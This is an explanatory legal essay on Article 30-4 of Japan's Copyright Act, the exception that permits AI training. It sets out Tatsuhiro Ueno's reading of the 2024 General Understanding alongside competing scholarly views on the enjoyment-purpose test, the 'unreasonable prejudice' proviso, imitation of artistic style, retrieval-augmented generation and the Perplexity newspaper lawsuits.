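# Tatsuhiro Ueno on the limits of Japan's AI training exception: Article 30-4 and "unreasonable prejudice"

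## The training exception and the two questions that limit it

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use protected works without the owner's permission, so long as they do not aim to enjoy, or let others enjoy, what those works express. This exception ordinarily covers training an AI model, whether by a company or a university. Since generative AI spread in 2023, creators, developers and lawyers in Japan have argued over its limits.

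Tatsuhiro Ueno, a professor of copyright law at Waseda University in Tokyo, sat on the Legal Subcommittee of the government's Cultural Council (the Subcommittee), which published a "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" in March 2024. He explains how he thinks people should read that document in his paper *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, which appeared in Japanese in 2024 and in English in February 2026.

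### Why training counts as copying

Japanese copyright covers only certain acts, such as reproduction, public transmission and transfer. Reading or remembering a novel is not one of them, so a person can learn from ten thousand novels without infringing copyright. But someone has to store the novels before software can process them. The Copyright Act, *著作権法* (1970), defines reproduction as remaking a work in tangible form, by printing, photography, recording or any other method. As Ueno explains, feeding works into a computer for machine learning meets that definition to the extent that it makes a physical copy, and a company may infringe even if it does all of this in-house.

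In the General Understanding (*AI と著作権に関する考え方について*, 2024), the Subcommittee lists four points at which copying can happen: collecting and processing data for a training set, pre-training a foundation model, giving an existing model additional training, and building a database of documents that a generative system looks up and uses in its answers. Whether pre-training and additional training make copies beyond those already in the data set depends on how the developer runs them.

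Copyright protects original expression. The Act defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments in the literary, scientific, artistic or musical field. This definition excludes bare facts, data, commonplace wording and ideas. The Subcommittee counts theories and artistic style as ideas, and it says ideas should stay free because protecting them would conflict with freedom of expression and academic freedom, and because free ideas lead to more works. A model may extract only facts and style from a picture, but the file the developer copies for training also contains the picture's expression. That intermediate copy is the main reason training needs an exception.

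### What Article 30-4 permits

The main clause of Article 30-4 allows anyone to use a work, by any method and as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. The article then gives three examples: tests for developing recording technology and the like, information analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work's expression. AI training comes under information analysis, which means extracting information about elements such as language, sounds or images from a large number of works, or a large volume of other data, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing it. The English translation that Ueno quotes says "other statistical analysis", but the Japanese text now in force omits "statistical", so the exception's coverage of deep learning should not depend on whether deep learning is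 a kind of statistics. A proviso withdraws the permission where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", in light of the nature and purpose of the work and the manner of its use.

Much of the exception's breadth comes from the absence of conditions that, as Ueno explains, other countries impose. Japan does not restrict who may do the analysis or for what purpose, so the exception treats a company training a model for profit the same way as a university laboratory. Copyright owners cannot opt out. The exception also covers acts other than reproduction, such as transmitting a data set to a partner. And the user need not have had lawful access to the work or started from a lawful copy. The wording of the Act supports Ueno on this last point, since Article 47-5, which covers minor displays of works alongside search or analysis results, expressly excludes anyone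 who knows that the source is infringing, and Article 30-4 contains no such exclusion.

Britain and the European Union limit such analysis more tightly than Japan does. According to Ueno's comparison in *生成ＡＩと情報解析規定* ("Generative AI and the Information Analysis Provision"), a set of slides from late February 2024, the British exception covers only non-commercial analysis, while the EU directive allows commercial analysis but lets rights holders opt out. Japan is less generous about contracts. British and Singaporean law bar contracts from overriding the exception, and EU law does so for scientific research, but Japanese law has no such bar.

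Japan's original exception for information analysis dates from 2009, five years before the British one, and by Ueno's account no country had enacted one earlier. It covered recording and adapting works for computer analysis, and its proviso excluded only databases made for analysts. The wider rule came from a review of how copyright should deal with new technology. In April 2017 the Copyright Subdivision, the Subcommittee's parent body, rejected a general clause like American fair use and proposed sorting uses by the harm they do to copyright owners. It recommended a broadly worded exception for uses that ordinarily do no harm, which it called the "first layer". The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the amendment in May 2018, and Article 30-4 in its present form took effect on 1 January 2019.

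### Ueno's case for the exception

Ueno had been urging Japan to use its exception since 2016, and in 2017 he began calling the country a "machine learning paradise". He meant only the training stage, and he adds that the exception does not excuse an infringing output. In 2021 he explained the law to readers abroad in *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, an article in the journal GRUR International. He was therefore already an advocate of the exception when he came to the Subcommittee, which is worth remembering when reading his account of its text.

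Ueno's advocacy rests on a theory of what copyright is for. In his slides he distinguishes three ways of justifying an exception for information analysis. The first is a public-interest justification, which holds that analysis feeds innovation, and he finds this reasoning in the preamble to the EU directive. The second, used by scholars including Christophe Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte, starts from a fundamental right to research, which the law must balance against the rights of owners. Both treat analysis as an intrusion on the owner's rights that needs a strong enough reason to excuse it. Under the third, which Ueno calls the inherent-limits approach, owners never had a right to control analysis, because it does not affect any interest that copyright needs to protect. The statute therefore only writes down a limit that already existed.

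Ueno thinks Japanese law comes closest to inherent limits, based on the record of the 2018 amendment. Although Article 30-4 is formally a limitation on a right, the people who prepared it described non-enjoyment uses as falling outside the normal exploitation of works and as not ordinarily harming owners. They said that information analysis in particular does not usually lead to anyone's enjoyment of the work, and so does not deprive the owner of an opportunity to be paid. Ueno compares trademark law, under which a business can put another's registered mark on something without infringing if the mark does not serve there as a sign of origin. He also cites European scholars with similar ideas. Rossana Ducato and Alain Strowel, for instance, argued in 2019 that text and data mining does not use a work "as a work", because it treats the work as a source of data and there is no public to enjoy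 it.

In the General Understanding, the Subcommittee describes the purpose of the 2018 amendment as promoting innovation by removing the need for individual permission where the effect on the market for works is small. That purpose combines a public-interest reason with a no-harm reason, so "closest to" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

The choice of theory matters because, if the exception were a sacrifice that creators make for industry, one could reasonably ask for a narrow reading of it or for payment in return. If owners never had a claim over analysis, there is no reason to pay them for it.

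Maeda (前田健), another legal scholar, made the supporting argument in January 2024, and Ueno quotes it at length. Maeda accepts that "paradise" is a fair enough description, since Japan leaves out many conditions that other countries impose. But he denies that this makes the exception too wide or that it sacrifices owners' interests for the sake of the AI business. He argues that works are cultural products made for people to appreciate, that copyright exists to encourage their creation, and that control over human enjoyment of works gives creators enough incentive. Owners do suffer when training would lead to someone enjoying the copied work, but Article 30-4 does not cover that case. Maeda also suggests that a test based on enjoyment may protect owners better than foreign distinctions between commercial and non-commercial use, or between research and other uses, because it tracks the interest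 that copyright protects.

This is a good argument for the line in principle. Its weak point is the word "enough", because whether income from human audiences will keep sustaining creators is an empirical question. One worry the Subcommittee collected from creators was that generative AI would take work away from them by producing material in their style.

Ueno also leaves open whether the line could move. He closes his slides by asking whether it is self-evident that non-enjoyment uses lie outside the normal exploitation of works, and whether the content of "non-enjoyment" could change with the times and technology. He calls this a long-term problem that leads back to the basic question of which uses copyright ought to cover. This is a substantial admission for someone who relies on inherent limits, because if the line can move, an owner may one day have a protected interest in a use that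 the law now leaves free.

### The General Understanding and its status

In June 2023 the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters asked for clarification of several points on AI and copyright, including the meaning of the proviso. The Subcommittee took up the work and met seven times between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024. It heard from rights holders, AI companies and users, and its members exchanged written comments on two further drafts between meetings. A public consultation from 23 January to 12 February 2024 received 24,938 comments, only 73 of them from organisations. The final text is dated 15 March 2024.

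The Subcommittee's document does not bind courts, as its cover states. The introduction explains that copyright law governs rights and duties between private parties, so judges deciding particular cases, rather than a ministry setting standards, should interpret it. There were hardly any Japanese decisions on generative AI at the time, and the Subcommittee thought it better to offer a view than to wait for them. It did not judge any existing system and left itself free to revise the text. Ueno stresses that the document is provisional, noting that even at the last meeting the secretariat suggested keeping "draft" in the title.

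Article 30-4 and the General Understanding appear unchanged as of early December 2026. In the Copyright Act as in force on 21 May 2026, the note under Article 30-4 records only that the article was added in 2012, when it did not yet mention information analysis, and rewritten in 2018. Parliament amended the Act in June 2026, but News On Japan's *Japan Expands Copyright to Include Background Music* describes a new right to royalties for recorded music played in cafes and other commercial premises and does not mention training.

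The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat still listed the March 2024 text of the General Understanding, and a July 2024 checklist based on it, in its April progress report, *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* (2026). The Agency for Cultural Affairs' notice *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第2回）を開催します* schedules the Copyright Subdivision's policy subcommittee to hear from industry bodies about piracy on 9 November.

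The government has been active on AI in areas adjacent to copyright. Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reported a non-binding code on transparency, and *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) covers a bill to amend a separate AI statute, mainly to address cyberattacks. Neither the code nor the bill changes what Article 30-4 permits.

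### The order of judgment

Anyone who wants to rely on Article 30-4 for training has to get past two tests, and the order matters.

The first question is whether the person copying the work has any enjoyment purpose. The Subcommittee takes "enjoyment" in roughly its dictionary sense and asks whether the act aims to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional wants through viewing, reading or hearing the work. Copying a painting to test a new printer does not have that aim. Both the developer's stated intentions and the outward circumstances count, including how it used the works and what led up to that use. Because the article requires that there be no enjoyment purpose, a developer who is mainly analysing data but also wants people to enjoy the copied works cannot rely on the exception at all. The proviso is then irrelevant, because there is no permission for it to withdraw.

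The question of unreasonable prejudice arises only if there is no enjoyment purpose. At that point the developer's purpose is already acceptable, and the remaining issue is how the use affects the copyright owner.

The two tests are separate, but people easily confuse them because someone who copies in order to reproduce a work's expression will often damage its market as well. The government's own request of June 2023 named only the proviso, and coexisting purposes became a major issue alongside it in the Subcommittee. An illustrator who proves lost sales has not yet shown that the developer had an enjoyment purpose, and a developer who set out to have a model reproduce the illustrator's drawings cannot rely on the exception by proving that sales held up. Even if the copying fails either test, a licence or another exception, such as Article 47-5, may still cover it.

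The same facts can bear on both questions. Suppose a developer further trains an existing image model on one illustrator's work. The court would first consider what the developer wants the model to output, to decide whether the training has a purpose of enjoyment. If it found that the developer was not trying to reproduce the drawings, it could then turn to the proviso, where the outputs' effect on the illustrator's livelihood would be relevant, if at all.

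## When training aims to reproduce a work's expression

Anyone who trains a model on drawings is analysing them, so most disputes over purpose are about whether the developer also wanted the model to reproduce those drawings for people. In the Subcommittee's view, Article 30-4 does not apply if the developer had even one such purpose alongside the analysis.

Matsushita (松下, 2025), in *機械学習への著作権法 30 条の 4の適用について* ("On Applying Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning"), quotes an example that the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave in 2023. A company copies photographs of a place to build a three-dimensional computer image of it. Working out the shape of the buildings and terrain is analysis. But if viewers can still perceive the photographs' essential expressive features in the finished image, the company also copied the photographs for people to look at, so it cannot rely on Article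 30-4.

The Subcommittee limits this test to enjoyment of the work that the developer copies. A developer can therefore hope to enjoy the model's new images without having an enjoyment purpose towards the training data. If every wish to please an audience counted, the exception would have little effect, since people who build image generators naturally hope that someone will like the images.

### Overfitting, small data sets and one creator's works

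The clearest case is deliberate overfitting. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new material, and engineers normally try to prevent this. If a developer causes overfitting during additional training so that the model will output all or part of the original expression in the data, the Subcommittee finds a coexisting enjoyment purpose. It finds the same purpose in collecting and processing the data beforehand. None of its examples concerns the pre-training of a foundation model.

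Additional training on a small data set is harder to judge. Techniques such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) let a developer adjust an existing model with relatively few examples, which then strongly influence its outputs. The developer may not intend the model to reproduce those examples. In this situation, the Subcommittee finds an enjoyment purpose if, and only if, the purpose can be assessed on the facts as producing outputs in which people directly perceive the original expression of the training data.

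Matsushita notices the shift from assuming there was no intention to looking for a purpose, and concludes that purpose is the real criterion in both situations. That seems right, since a court can infer a purpose from the design of the training.

Much of the public worry was about developers who train a model on a few works by one creator and can then imitate that person's style. Style alone is an idea, so training that yields only a similar style does not fail this test, although Echi, a copyright scholar, would apply the proviso to some of this training. The Subcommittee points out, however, that a few works by one person may share more than style. Thirty drawings of the same character, for instance, may repeat the same original design of face and costume. If the developer copies them to make the model output that shared expression, Article 30-4 does not apply.

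### Proving the purpose

A court has to decide what the developer's purpose was at the time of copying, and the finished model's later output is only evidence of that purpose. The Subcommittee says that when a model's output shares original expression with a training work, this alone is not ordinarily enough to infer that the developer had an enjoyment purpose. If such outputs are "remarkably" frequent, that may be one factor in drawing the inference.

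Ueno says that "remarkably" was added in response to a written comment he made on 2 January 2024. The draft of 20 December 2023 had referred only to outputs that occurred frequently. He objected that businesses might feel forced to assume that they could not use Article 30-4 unless they took measures to prevent at least "frequent occurrences".

The change matters most to developers of large general models. These models answer so many requests that even a tiny rate of overlap can produce many overlapping outputs. Under the December wording, a cautious developer might have concluded that it had to suppress these outputs or lose the exception for the works concerned. That would have turned a rule of evidence into something close to a duty to filter. On Ueno's reading of the final text, frequent overlap does not by itself establish an enjoyment purpose. But nobody has set a numerical threshold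 for "remarkably", and the Subcommittee does not say whether courts should look at the number of overlapping outputs or their share of all outputs.

The Subcommittee does not count near-copies against the developer, however frequent they are, if users deliberately prompted the model to produce them. This makes the test harder for copyright owners to satisfy, because extracting a work with carefully chosen prompts shows that the model can reproduce it but shows little about why the developer trained the model.

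The Subcommittee records an opinion that effective technical measures against infringing outputs may support an inference that the developer had no enjoyment purpose. Some companies, for example, block prompts that name existing artists or ask for the original expression of an existing work. The opinion appears in a footnote and carries less weight than the views the Subcommittee adopts as its own. The absence of such measures also does not show that a developer wanted its system to reproduce existing works.

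### Whether analysis can ever be enjoyment

All of this assumes that someone can copy a work for information analysis and for enjoyment at the same time. Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe disagree. As Ueno summarises their view, use for information analysis is always a non-enjoyment use. Takabe spoke on the subject at a meeting of the Copyright Subdivision on 19 March 2024, four days after the date of the General Understanding.

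The wording of Article 30-4 supports them. It lists information analysis as an example of non-enjoyment use, so a developer who shows that the copying was for analysis has arguably shown non-enjoyment already. Requiring separate proof would make the examples largely pointless. According to Matsushita, Echi also argues that generating content is a different process from training, and that lawmakers in 2018 assumed that nobody enjoys a work when someone merely feeds it to an AI.

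Matsushita, a practising lawyer, agrees and cites the government's papers from January 2018. These distinguish recognising a work's expression (finding out what it is) from enjoying it (savouring it), and treat recognition as necessary for enjoyment. According to the papers, a computer does not normally display the works to anyone during machine learning, so nobody recognises or enjoys their expression. Matsushita concludes that the question of an enjoyment purpose does not arise.

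An official who worked on the amendment gave an example that counts against this argument. A company scans books for its customers by a fully automatic process. Nobody reads the books during the scanning, but it has an enjoyment purpose because the customers will read the files. Matsushita replies that training is different because it produces only a model, a set of numerical weights that nobody can read as a story or look at as a picture. Outputs appear only after a further act, often by someone else.

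This reply works well for a general model but less well for a deliberately overfitted one. The Subcommittee thinks a model that is highly likely to output material similar to its training data may itself count as a copy of that data. A developer who builds such a model so that customers can obtain the originals is in much the same position as the scanning company.

Matsushita also argues from history. The 2009 exception for information analysis had no enjoyment test, and a Diet committee resolved in 2018 that uses the earlier law permitted should remain lawful. Someone who tunes a translation model to write more polished prose arguably wants it to produce expression like that in the training texts, and the 2009 exception allowed them to copy those texts. The resolution is good evidence of what legislators intended, but they also enacted new wording that centres on enjoyment.

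Ueno defends the official position by pointing to the structure of the Act. Since 2018, both Article 30-4 and Article 47-5 have covered information analysis. Under Article 47-5, someone who provides the results of an analysis may also show minor parts of the works and make copies to prepare for this. Ueno therefore finds it "understandable" that the Subcommittee applies only Article 47-5 where the developer contemplates output of the original work. He does not claim that this is the only possible reading, and he reports the opposing view without calling it wrong.

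Maeda, who defended the exception in January 2024, argues that if Article 30-4 already covered analysis with an enjoyment purpose, the legislature would not have needed to permit preparatory copying separately in Article 47-5. Matsushita answers that both articles can cover the same copying, since the permission in Article 47-5 concerns only preparation for showing results. Statutes sometimes contain overlapping permissions, so the redundancy supports the official reading but does not prove it. Matsushita acknowledges that many scholars have supported that reading since the General Understanding came out.

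The disagreement may affect fewer cases than expected. Takabe suggests that a court could reach the official result by finding that the training was not information analysis, that it went beyond what was necessary, or that the proviso applied. Matsushita would reject most of these grounds and allow the training even where the developer wants the model to reproduce expression.

### Liability for outputs as an alternative

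Matsushita still wants such developers to face liability, but argues that copyright owners should pursue them over the outputs. In the Rokuraku II case of 2011, the Supreme Court held that a company can count as the copier of television programmes if it receives the broadcasts and feeds them into recording machines under its control, even if its customers operate the machines. A court could treat an AI developer similarly when users generate infringing material. Matsushita doubts that the facts proving an enjoyment purpose differ much from those that would make a developer responsible for outputs. Very frequent near-copies, for example, would be evidence of both. If the facts largely overlap, it would be better to wait and see how people use the model than to deter lawful training by judging it in advance.

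Liability for outputs may come too late or miss the developer. Matsushita concedes that it is uncertain when a court would treat the developer as the infringer, and that copyright owners who want an early injunction have a practical reason to challenge the training. Takabe thinks developers will count as the infringers of users' outputs only in limited cases, and that they are usually better described as helping the user. Matsushita reads the Act as allowing an owner to obtain an injunction against an infringer but not against someone who only helps. An illustrator who wanted to stop a model before its release might therefore have no effective claim.

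### What Article 47-5 permits

Article 47-5 can apply even when a work is used for an enjoyment purpose, but its other conditions are much stricter than those of Article 30-4. It mainly covers services that search for information, or analyse it by computer, and provide the results. The service must create new knowledge or information in a way that helps people make use of works, and the operator must follow standards in a cabinet order.

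Such an operator may use publicly available works as far as the service requires, if the use is incidental and minor. A use is "incidental" if it accompanies the search or analysis. An operator whose main aim is to supply the works' expression does not qualify. Whether a use is "minor" depends on factors such as the proportion of the work shown, the amount shown and the precision of the display, so a small, low-resolution picture is easier to justify than a full-size one. Article 47-5 also has its own proviso against unreasonable prejudice to the owner.

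Ueno gives two examples from earlier official and scholarly explanations. A plagiarism checker compares an essay with a large body of literature and shows the matching passages along with its finding. A medical service analyses case reports and research, recommends a treatment for a patient, and shows extracts from the material it relied on. In both services, the user mainly wants the result, and the extracts support it.

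Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can work in a similar way. The operator copies documents and converts their content into vectors, lists of numbers that let a computer find passages related to a question. The system then retrieves passages relevant to a user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. In the Subcommittee's view, Article 30-4 may cover the copying if the operator does not aim to output the documents' original expression. If the operator does have that aim, Article 30-4 does not apply, but Article 47-5 may permit minor extracts in the answers and the copying done to prepare them. Anything beyond minor use ordinarily needs a licence.

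### Three cases

A general language model may very rarely repeat a paragraph from a newspaper article in its training data. That output may infringe copyright, but it is weak evidence of the developer's purpose in copying the article, and weaker still if most repetitions come from users who paste in the opening sentences and ask for the rest. On the official reading, Article 30-4 would ordinarily still cover the training, subject to the proviso. But a developer who knows that the model repeats articles remarkably often, and copies the same articles to train the next version without doing anything about it, would find it harder to deny an enjoyment purpose.

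The result is different for a company that tunes an image model on 30 drawings by one illustrator so that it will redraw their characters. If the characters' design is original expression, the company wants people to see that expression in the outputs, so Article 30-4 does not apply. The company could argue that it only wanted the illustrator's style, but its choice of drawings and its advertising for the model might show otherwise. Article 47-5 would not help either. The Subcommittee notes that a use is not incidental to the processing when an existing picture's expression becomes part of a newly generated one.

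The company would therefore need a licence. Without one, it could face a claim for damages and an order to remove the drawings from any data set it was likely to use again. The Subcommittee thinks that courts would ordinarily refuse to order a developer to destroy a trained model, but might often do so if the developer had an enjoyment purpose. A fan who trained the same model at home for personal use could be in a better position, because Article 30 permits private copying, though it would not allow the fan to pass the data set on to others.

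A RAG news service is the hardest of the three to judge, and Japanese newspapers have sued over a version of it. Perplexity, an American company, runs what Nishimura & Asahi (2025) describe as an answer engine, which collects information from the web and summarises it to answer users' questions. Three Yomiuri Shimbun companies sued it in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025, seeking about ¥2.17 billion (The Star, *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles*, 2025). About 120,000 articles are at issue, used between February and June of that year (Arab News, *Major Japan newspaper sues ‘free-riding’ AI firm Perplexity*, 2025). Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei filed their suit on 26 August, seeking ¥2.2 billion each.

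Perplexity disputes the claims in both suits, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026) and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). Both entries date from May 2026, and there appears to be no judgment yet.

As Nishimura & Asahi explain, Yomiuri bases its copyright claim on the rights of reproduction (Article 21) and public transmission (Article 23). It wants the court to stop the copying and order Perplexity to delete the copies. According to Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Asahi and Nikkei rely on the same two rights and the right of adaptation, and allege that Perplexity ignored robots.txt instructions.

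It is not clear from these accounts whether Perplexity relies on Article 30-4 or Article 47-5, but they are the most natural exceptions for a service of this kind. Under Article 30-4, the court would have to ask whether Perplexity copied the news articles to output their original expression. Yomiuri complains of answers with content similar to its articles, but much of a news report is fact, which anyone may repeat. If the answers reproduce the newspapers' own wording, the question would be whether Article 47-5 covers that use as minor and incidental. News articles are short, so even a few sentences may be a substantial proportion of one.

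Some claims in the suits do not depend on either exception, so the court would have to decide them even if it found that Perplexity was free to copy the articles. Yomiuri also claims in tort for lost advertising income. According to Fortune (2025), Asahi and Nikkei say Perplexity breached the Unfair Competition Prevention Act by attributing false information to their articles.

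## Which harms count as unreasonable prejudice, and whether imitating a style is one

A developer with no enjoyment purpose can still lose the exception under the proviso. The Subcommittee's test for unreasonable prejudice is whether the use conflicts with the market in which the owner exploits the work or obstructs potential future sales. Courts should weigh all the circumstances, including advances in technology and changes in how people use works, and should also consider the effect on the particular work that the developer copied.

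The wording is deliberately loose because Article 30-4 covers every kind of non-enjoyment use, nobody can foresee them all, and a work may have several markets. But the test gives little guidance on which lost sales matter. If an illustrator loses commissions to an image model trained on their drawings, one could call that either an obstruction of future sales or simply competition.

### Ueno's narrow reading

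Ueno would answer most of this question from the provision's history. The 2009 exception excluded only databases made for analysts, so nobody needed permission to record or adapt any other work for computer analysis, even to build a competing product. In his 2017 column on the "machine learning paradise", which Echi (2020) quotes in *AI生成物・機械学習と著作権法* ("AI-Generated Works, Machine Learning and Copyright Law"), Ueno wrote that someone could lawfully feed all of Hayao Miyazaki's Ghibli films into a computer to develop an AI that makes new films in Miyazaki's style, or do the same with Akira Toriyama's manga.

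The 2018 amendment replaced the old proviso with the present general wording. Ueno argues that analysts lost no freedom through this change, for two reasons. First, lawmakers placed non-enjoyment uses in the harmless "first layer", so unreasonable prejudice should be rare. Second, lawmakers meant to widen the exception, and committees in both houses of the Diet confirmed this by resolving to preserve existing freedoms. He concludes that for acts already lawful before the amendment, the proviso "fundamentally" applies only to analysis databases.

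Ueno allows that the proviso may apply more broadly to acts the amendment newly made lawful, such as transferring a data set, transmitting it to the public, and analysing works without a computer. This makes his reading less generous to developers than it first appears. A company that copies illustrations to train its own model would face only the database limit, but if it sent the same illustrations to a partner, other kinds of harm might also count.

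The argument from continuity may have a larger gap. The old exception covered only "statistical" analysis, and Echi counts the algebraic and geometric analysis used in deep learning among the things the amendment newly permitted. If deep learning was not statistical analysis in the old sense, much of modern AI training was not lawful before the amendment, and the argument would not apply to it. Echi, however, treats machine learning as something the old exception already allowed.

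### The case for a broader proviso

Echi reads the present proviso literally. He imagines a developer who copies every Disney film shown in Japan to build an AI that makes new films in the Disney style. The old exception allowed this even though the new films would compete with the originals. The present proviso does not mention databases, and using Disney's films to make possible competitors seems to obstruct the originals' potential sales. The amendment may therefore have reduced analysts' freedom in this respect, although it increased it in most others.

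Echi cites contrary evidence from a government witness, who told a House of Representatives committee that the basic thinking behind the old proviso would not change. The witness's example of unreasonable prejudice was copying, without permission, a database that its owner offers for analysis.

Yoshiyuki Tamura (田村善之, 2025), another copyright scholar, rejects Ueno's reading more directly. In *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* ("Copyright Law Issues Surrounding Generative AI"), he points out that the proviso is a general clause and that nothing in its wording limits it to databases. He thinks legislative history is a weak guide once circumstances have changed as much as they have with generative AI. The Diet's resolutions also do not bind courts.

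The change in circumstances may be smaller than Tamura suggests. As the Subcommittee notes, AI that could generate material on human instructions already existed when the government was preparing the amendment, and an official plan had discussed it in 2016. Still, the main difficulty for Ueno is that lawmakers could have kept the old limit by repeating it, but chose general words instead.

The Subcommittee did not choose between the narrow and broader readings. In one footnote it records the narrow reading as an opinion, and in the next it adds that its discussion of databases does not imply that the proviso is limited to them, so a cautious developer cannot assume that it is. The Subcommittee's instruction to weigh all the circumstances fits the broader reading better, but this is not conclusive, because the proviso also applies to non-enjoyment uses unrelated to information analysis.

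### Training on one creator's works

The breadth of the proviso matters most for targeted training. Ueno describes systems trained extensively on Studio Ghibli films alone, or on Toriyama's manga or the Beatles' music, that then produce large amounts of material with the same style or worldview. If none of this material contains original expression from the training works, and the developer never wanted it to, then the outputs do not infringe copyright, the training has no enjoyment purpose, and the creator's only complaint is the loss of customers.

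On the narrow reading, the complaint fails because films, manga and songs are not analysis databases. The Subcommittee's majority reaches the same result without adopting that reading. They accept that AI output might replace demand for a particular creator or work, but they do not regard this as unreasonable prejudice under copyright law if the output shares no original expression with the works used for training.

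The text then reports that "a certain number" of opinions differed. On this minority view, the "interests of the copyright owner" in the proviso are not necessarily the same as damage from infringement, so lost demand could count. Ueno says members argued intensely over the passage. It is the only place where the document gives the more cautious members' opinion in the main text instead of a footnote. The majority view is therefore the official one, but a court that preferred the minority view would find it in the same document.

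The Subcommittee also says that, apart from copyright, someone who generates imitations in bulk may be liable in tort if they deliberately or negligently harm another person's business or personal interests and the other requirements for liability are met.

### Whether lost demand is enough

Ueno objects to the minority view mainly because copyright does not protect style. If the outputs imitate only style, it is hard to say that the training harms the copyright owner's interests, and even harder to call that harm unreasonable.

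The minority's point about "interests" is stronger than it may look. Everyone accepts that the proviso covers analysis databases, whose owners can be harmed without any infringing output. Someone who copies such a database may extract only facts from it and publish nothing that resembles it, but the owner has still lost a sale. However, the lost sale is of the copied work itself. A customer who watches an AI-generated film in the Ghibli style has chosen a different film, and Studio Ghibli could not have complained if human animators working in the same style had won that customer.

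A supporter of the minority view might answer that the developer, unlike human animators, needs to copy the films into a data set, and owners ordinarily control copying. This explains why the legal test of harm applies to the developer and not to the animators, but not why losing customers to a lawful competitor should count as harm under that test.

Echi gives a practical reason for controlling training. Once a Disney-style film is on the market, a claim over it may come too late, and if the film borrows only a style, there is no claim. He notes that many countries dealt with this by restricting commercial analysis. The point about delay is persuasive for films that infringe, but for other films, the argument would have copyright law restrict training to prevent works that the law deliberately allows.

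Ueno also draws a comparison with reverse engineering software. A programmer might copy a rival's program to study it, then use its algorithms, which copyright does not protect, to write a competing program. Nobody disputes that the main clause of Article 30-4 covers this copying. If lost demand triggered the proviso, the rival could apparently object to this copying too.

The comparison shows that competition alone cannot be the test, but it is less helpful on the question of scale. Someone still has to write the competing program, whereas a model can produce an almost unlimited number of pictures in an illustrator's style, and courts are supposed to take changes in technology into account. But anyone who relies on scale has to explain why a large enough amount of lawful competition becomes unreasonable.

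Ueno is also concerned that the minority view would discourage developers from building specialised models for large-scale generation. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect, and some developers could buy licences. Still, the uncertainty would be a real burden, because before copying anything, a developer would have to predict how far the finished model might replace demand for the creator's work, and the minority does not say how much replacement is too much.

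The two sides may be closer than this suggests. According to Tamura, Echi's more recent position, from 2024, is that the proviso should protect only styles that are very close to expression and whose protection would have little effect on other creators. Tamura suspects that many of these styles would count as expression anyway. Ueno cites another scholar, Toshiya Kaneko, as supporting the cautious view, but Tamura reads Kaneko as concerned with models that are fairly likely to reproduce expression from their training works and lack adequate safeguards.

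The line between style and expression is uncertain. In a 2009 case about illustrations in a book called *Mansion Dokuhon*, the Osaka District Court found that the defendant's drawings were not similar enough to the plaintiff's to infringe, and scholars disagree about the result. Tamura thinks the court was right, because the drawings shared the kind of style that should stay free to use. Someone who thinks the court was wrong could protect the plaintiff through the ordinary rules on infringement, without broadening the proviso.

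### Which markets count

Matsushita would exclude claims about style by limiting the proviso's protection to income from markets for non-enjoyment uses. Income from selling a data set to AI developers would count, but income from cinema tickets would not, because the audience pays to enjoy the film. If a specialised model reduces ticket sales, he regards the loss as a practical disadvantage that the proviso does not directly take into account.

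This reading fits the structure of Article 30-4 well and explains why analysis databases are the standard example. Unlike Ueno's reading, it is not tied to databases in principle. But it is hard to decide when a market exists. If any offer of a training licence created one, owners could bring free uses back under their control by putting a price on them. Companies' willingness to pay would also be weak evidence of a market. Tamura cites Echi's point that companies sometimes buy unnecessary licences to avoid disputes.

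Tamura starts from the purpose of Article 30-4, which he thinks is to keep copyright from stopping people from processing the enormous quantity of material now online. If courts considered only the harm to owners, he fears, a large enough loss would always defeat the exception. He would therefore apply the proviso only where developers can respect an owner's wishes without giving up processing on that scale. A password meets this test, as does a standard machine-readable signal that crawlers can obey automatically. The availability of a licence is not enough, because developers would have to look for one for every work they collect.

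Owners who take such precautions would get more protection under Tamura's reading than under Ueno's. Tamura expects Ueno to reply that owners have no claim over non-enjoyment uses, and answers that Ueno already accepts such a claim for analysis databases. This is a fair point, because if copyright can protect one market for analysis, the inherent-limits theory does not by itself rule out protecting others.

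Tamura agrees with Ueno about style, however. He accepts that imitating a famous manga artist once took considerable skill and that AI now lets anyone do it. But if many more people can produce good work, he argues, society has less need to encourage creation by extending copyright. He also warns that expanded rights are politically hard to cut back. His argument about encouragement is open to doubt, because people may be able to make pictures easily in existing styles without continuing to develop new ones.

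Tamura's test also does not produce this result on its own. A developer who trains a model on one artist's drawings could leave that artist out without any loss to large-scale processing, so the proviso might well apply under that test. To reject the artist's claim, Tamura also needs the premise that copyright owners have no protected interest in style.

### Pirated copies

Training on pirated copies may do a different kind of harm, by sending traffic and advertising income to the sites that host them. Article 30-4 does not require a lawful source, so a copyright owner who objects has to rely on the proviso.

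The Subcommittee does not treat the use of pirated copies as unreasonable prejudice in itself. It accepts that developers often cannot recognise these copies, since only the owner can say for certain whether a copy had permission. Infringing copies also range from whole manga on pirate sites to social media posts that fall just outside the rules on quotation. But the Subcommittee says developers should strictly refrain from collecting data from a site they know carries pirated works, and it encourages owners to tell developers which sites do.

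Knowingly collecting data from such a site has its main legal consequence if the model later produces infringing material. The Subcommittee thinks a court is then more likely to hold the developer responsible for the output. The proviso appears only in a footnote, which records an opinion that the proviso is more likely to apply if the developer knew, or should have known, that the copy was pirated.

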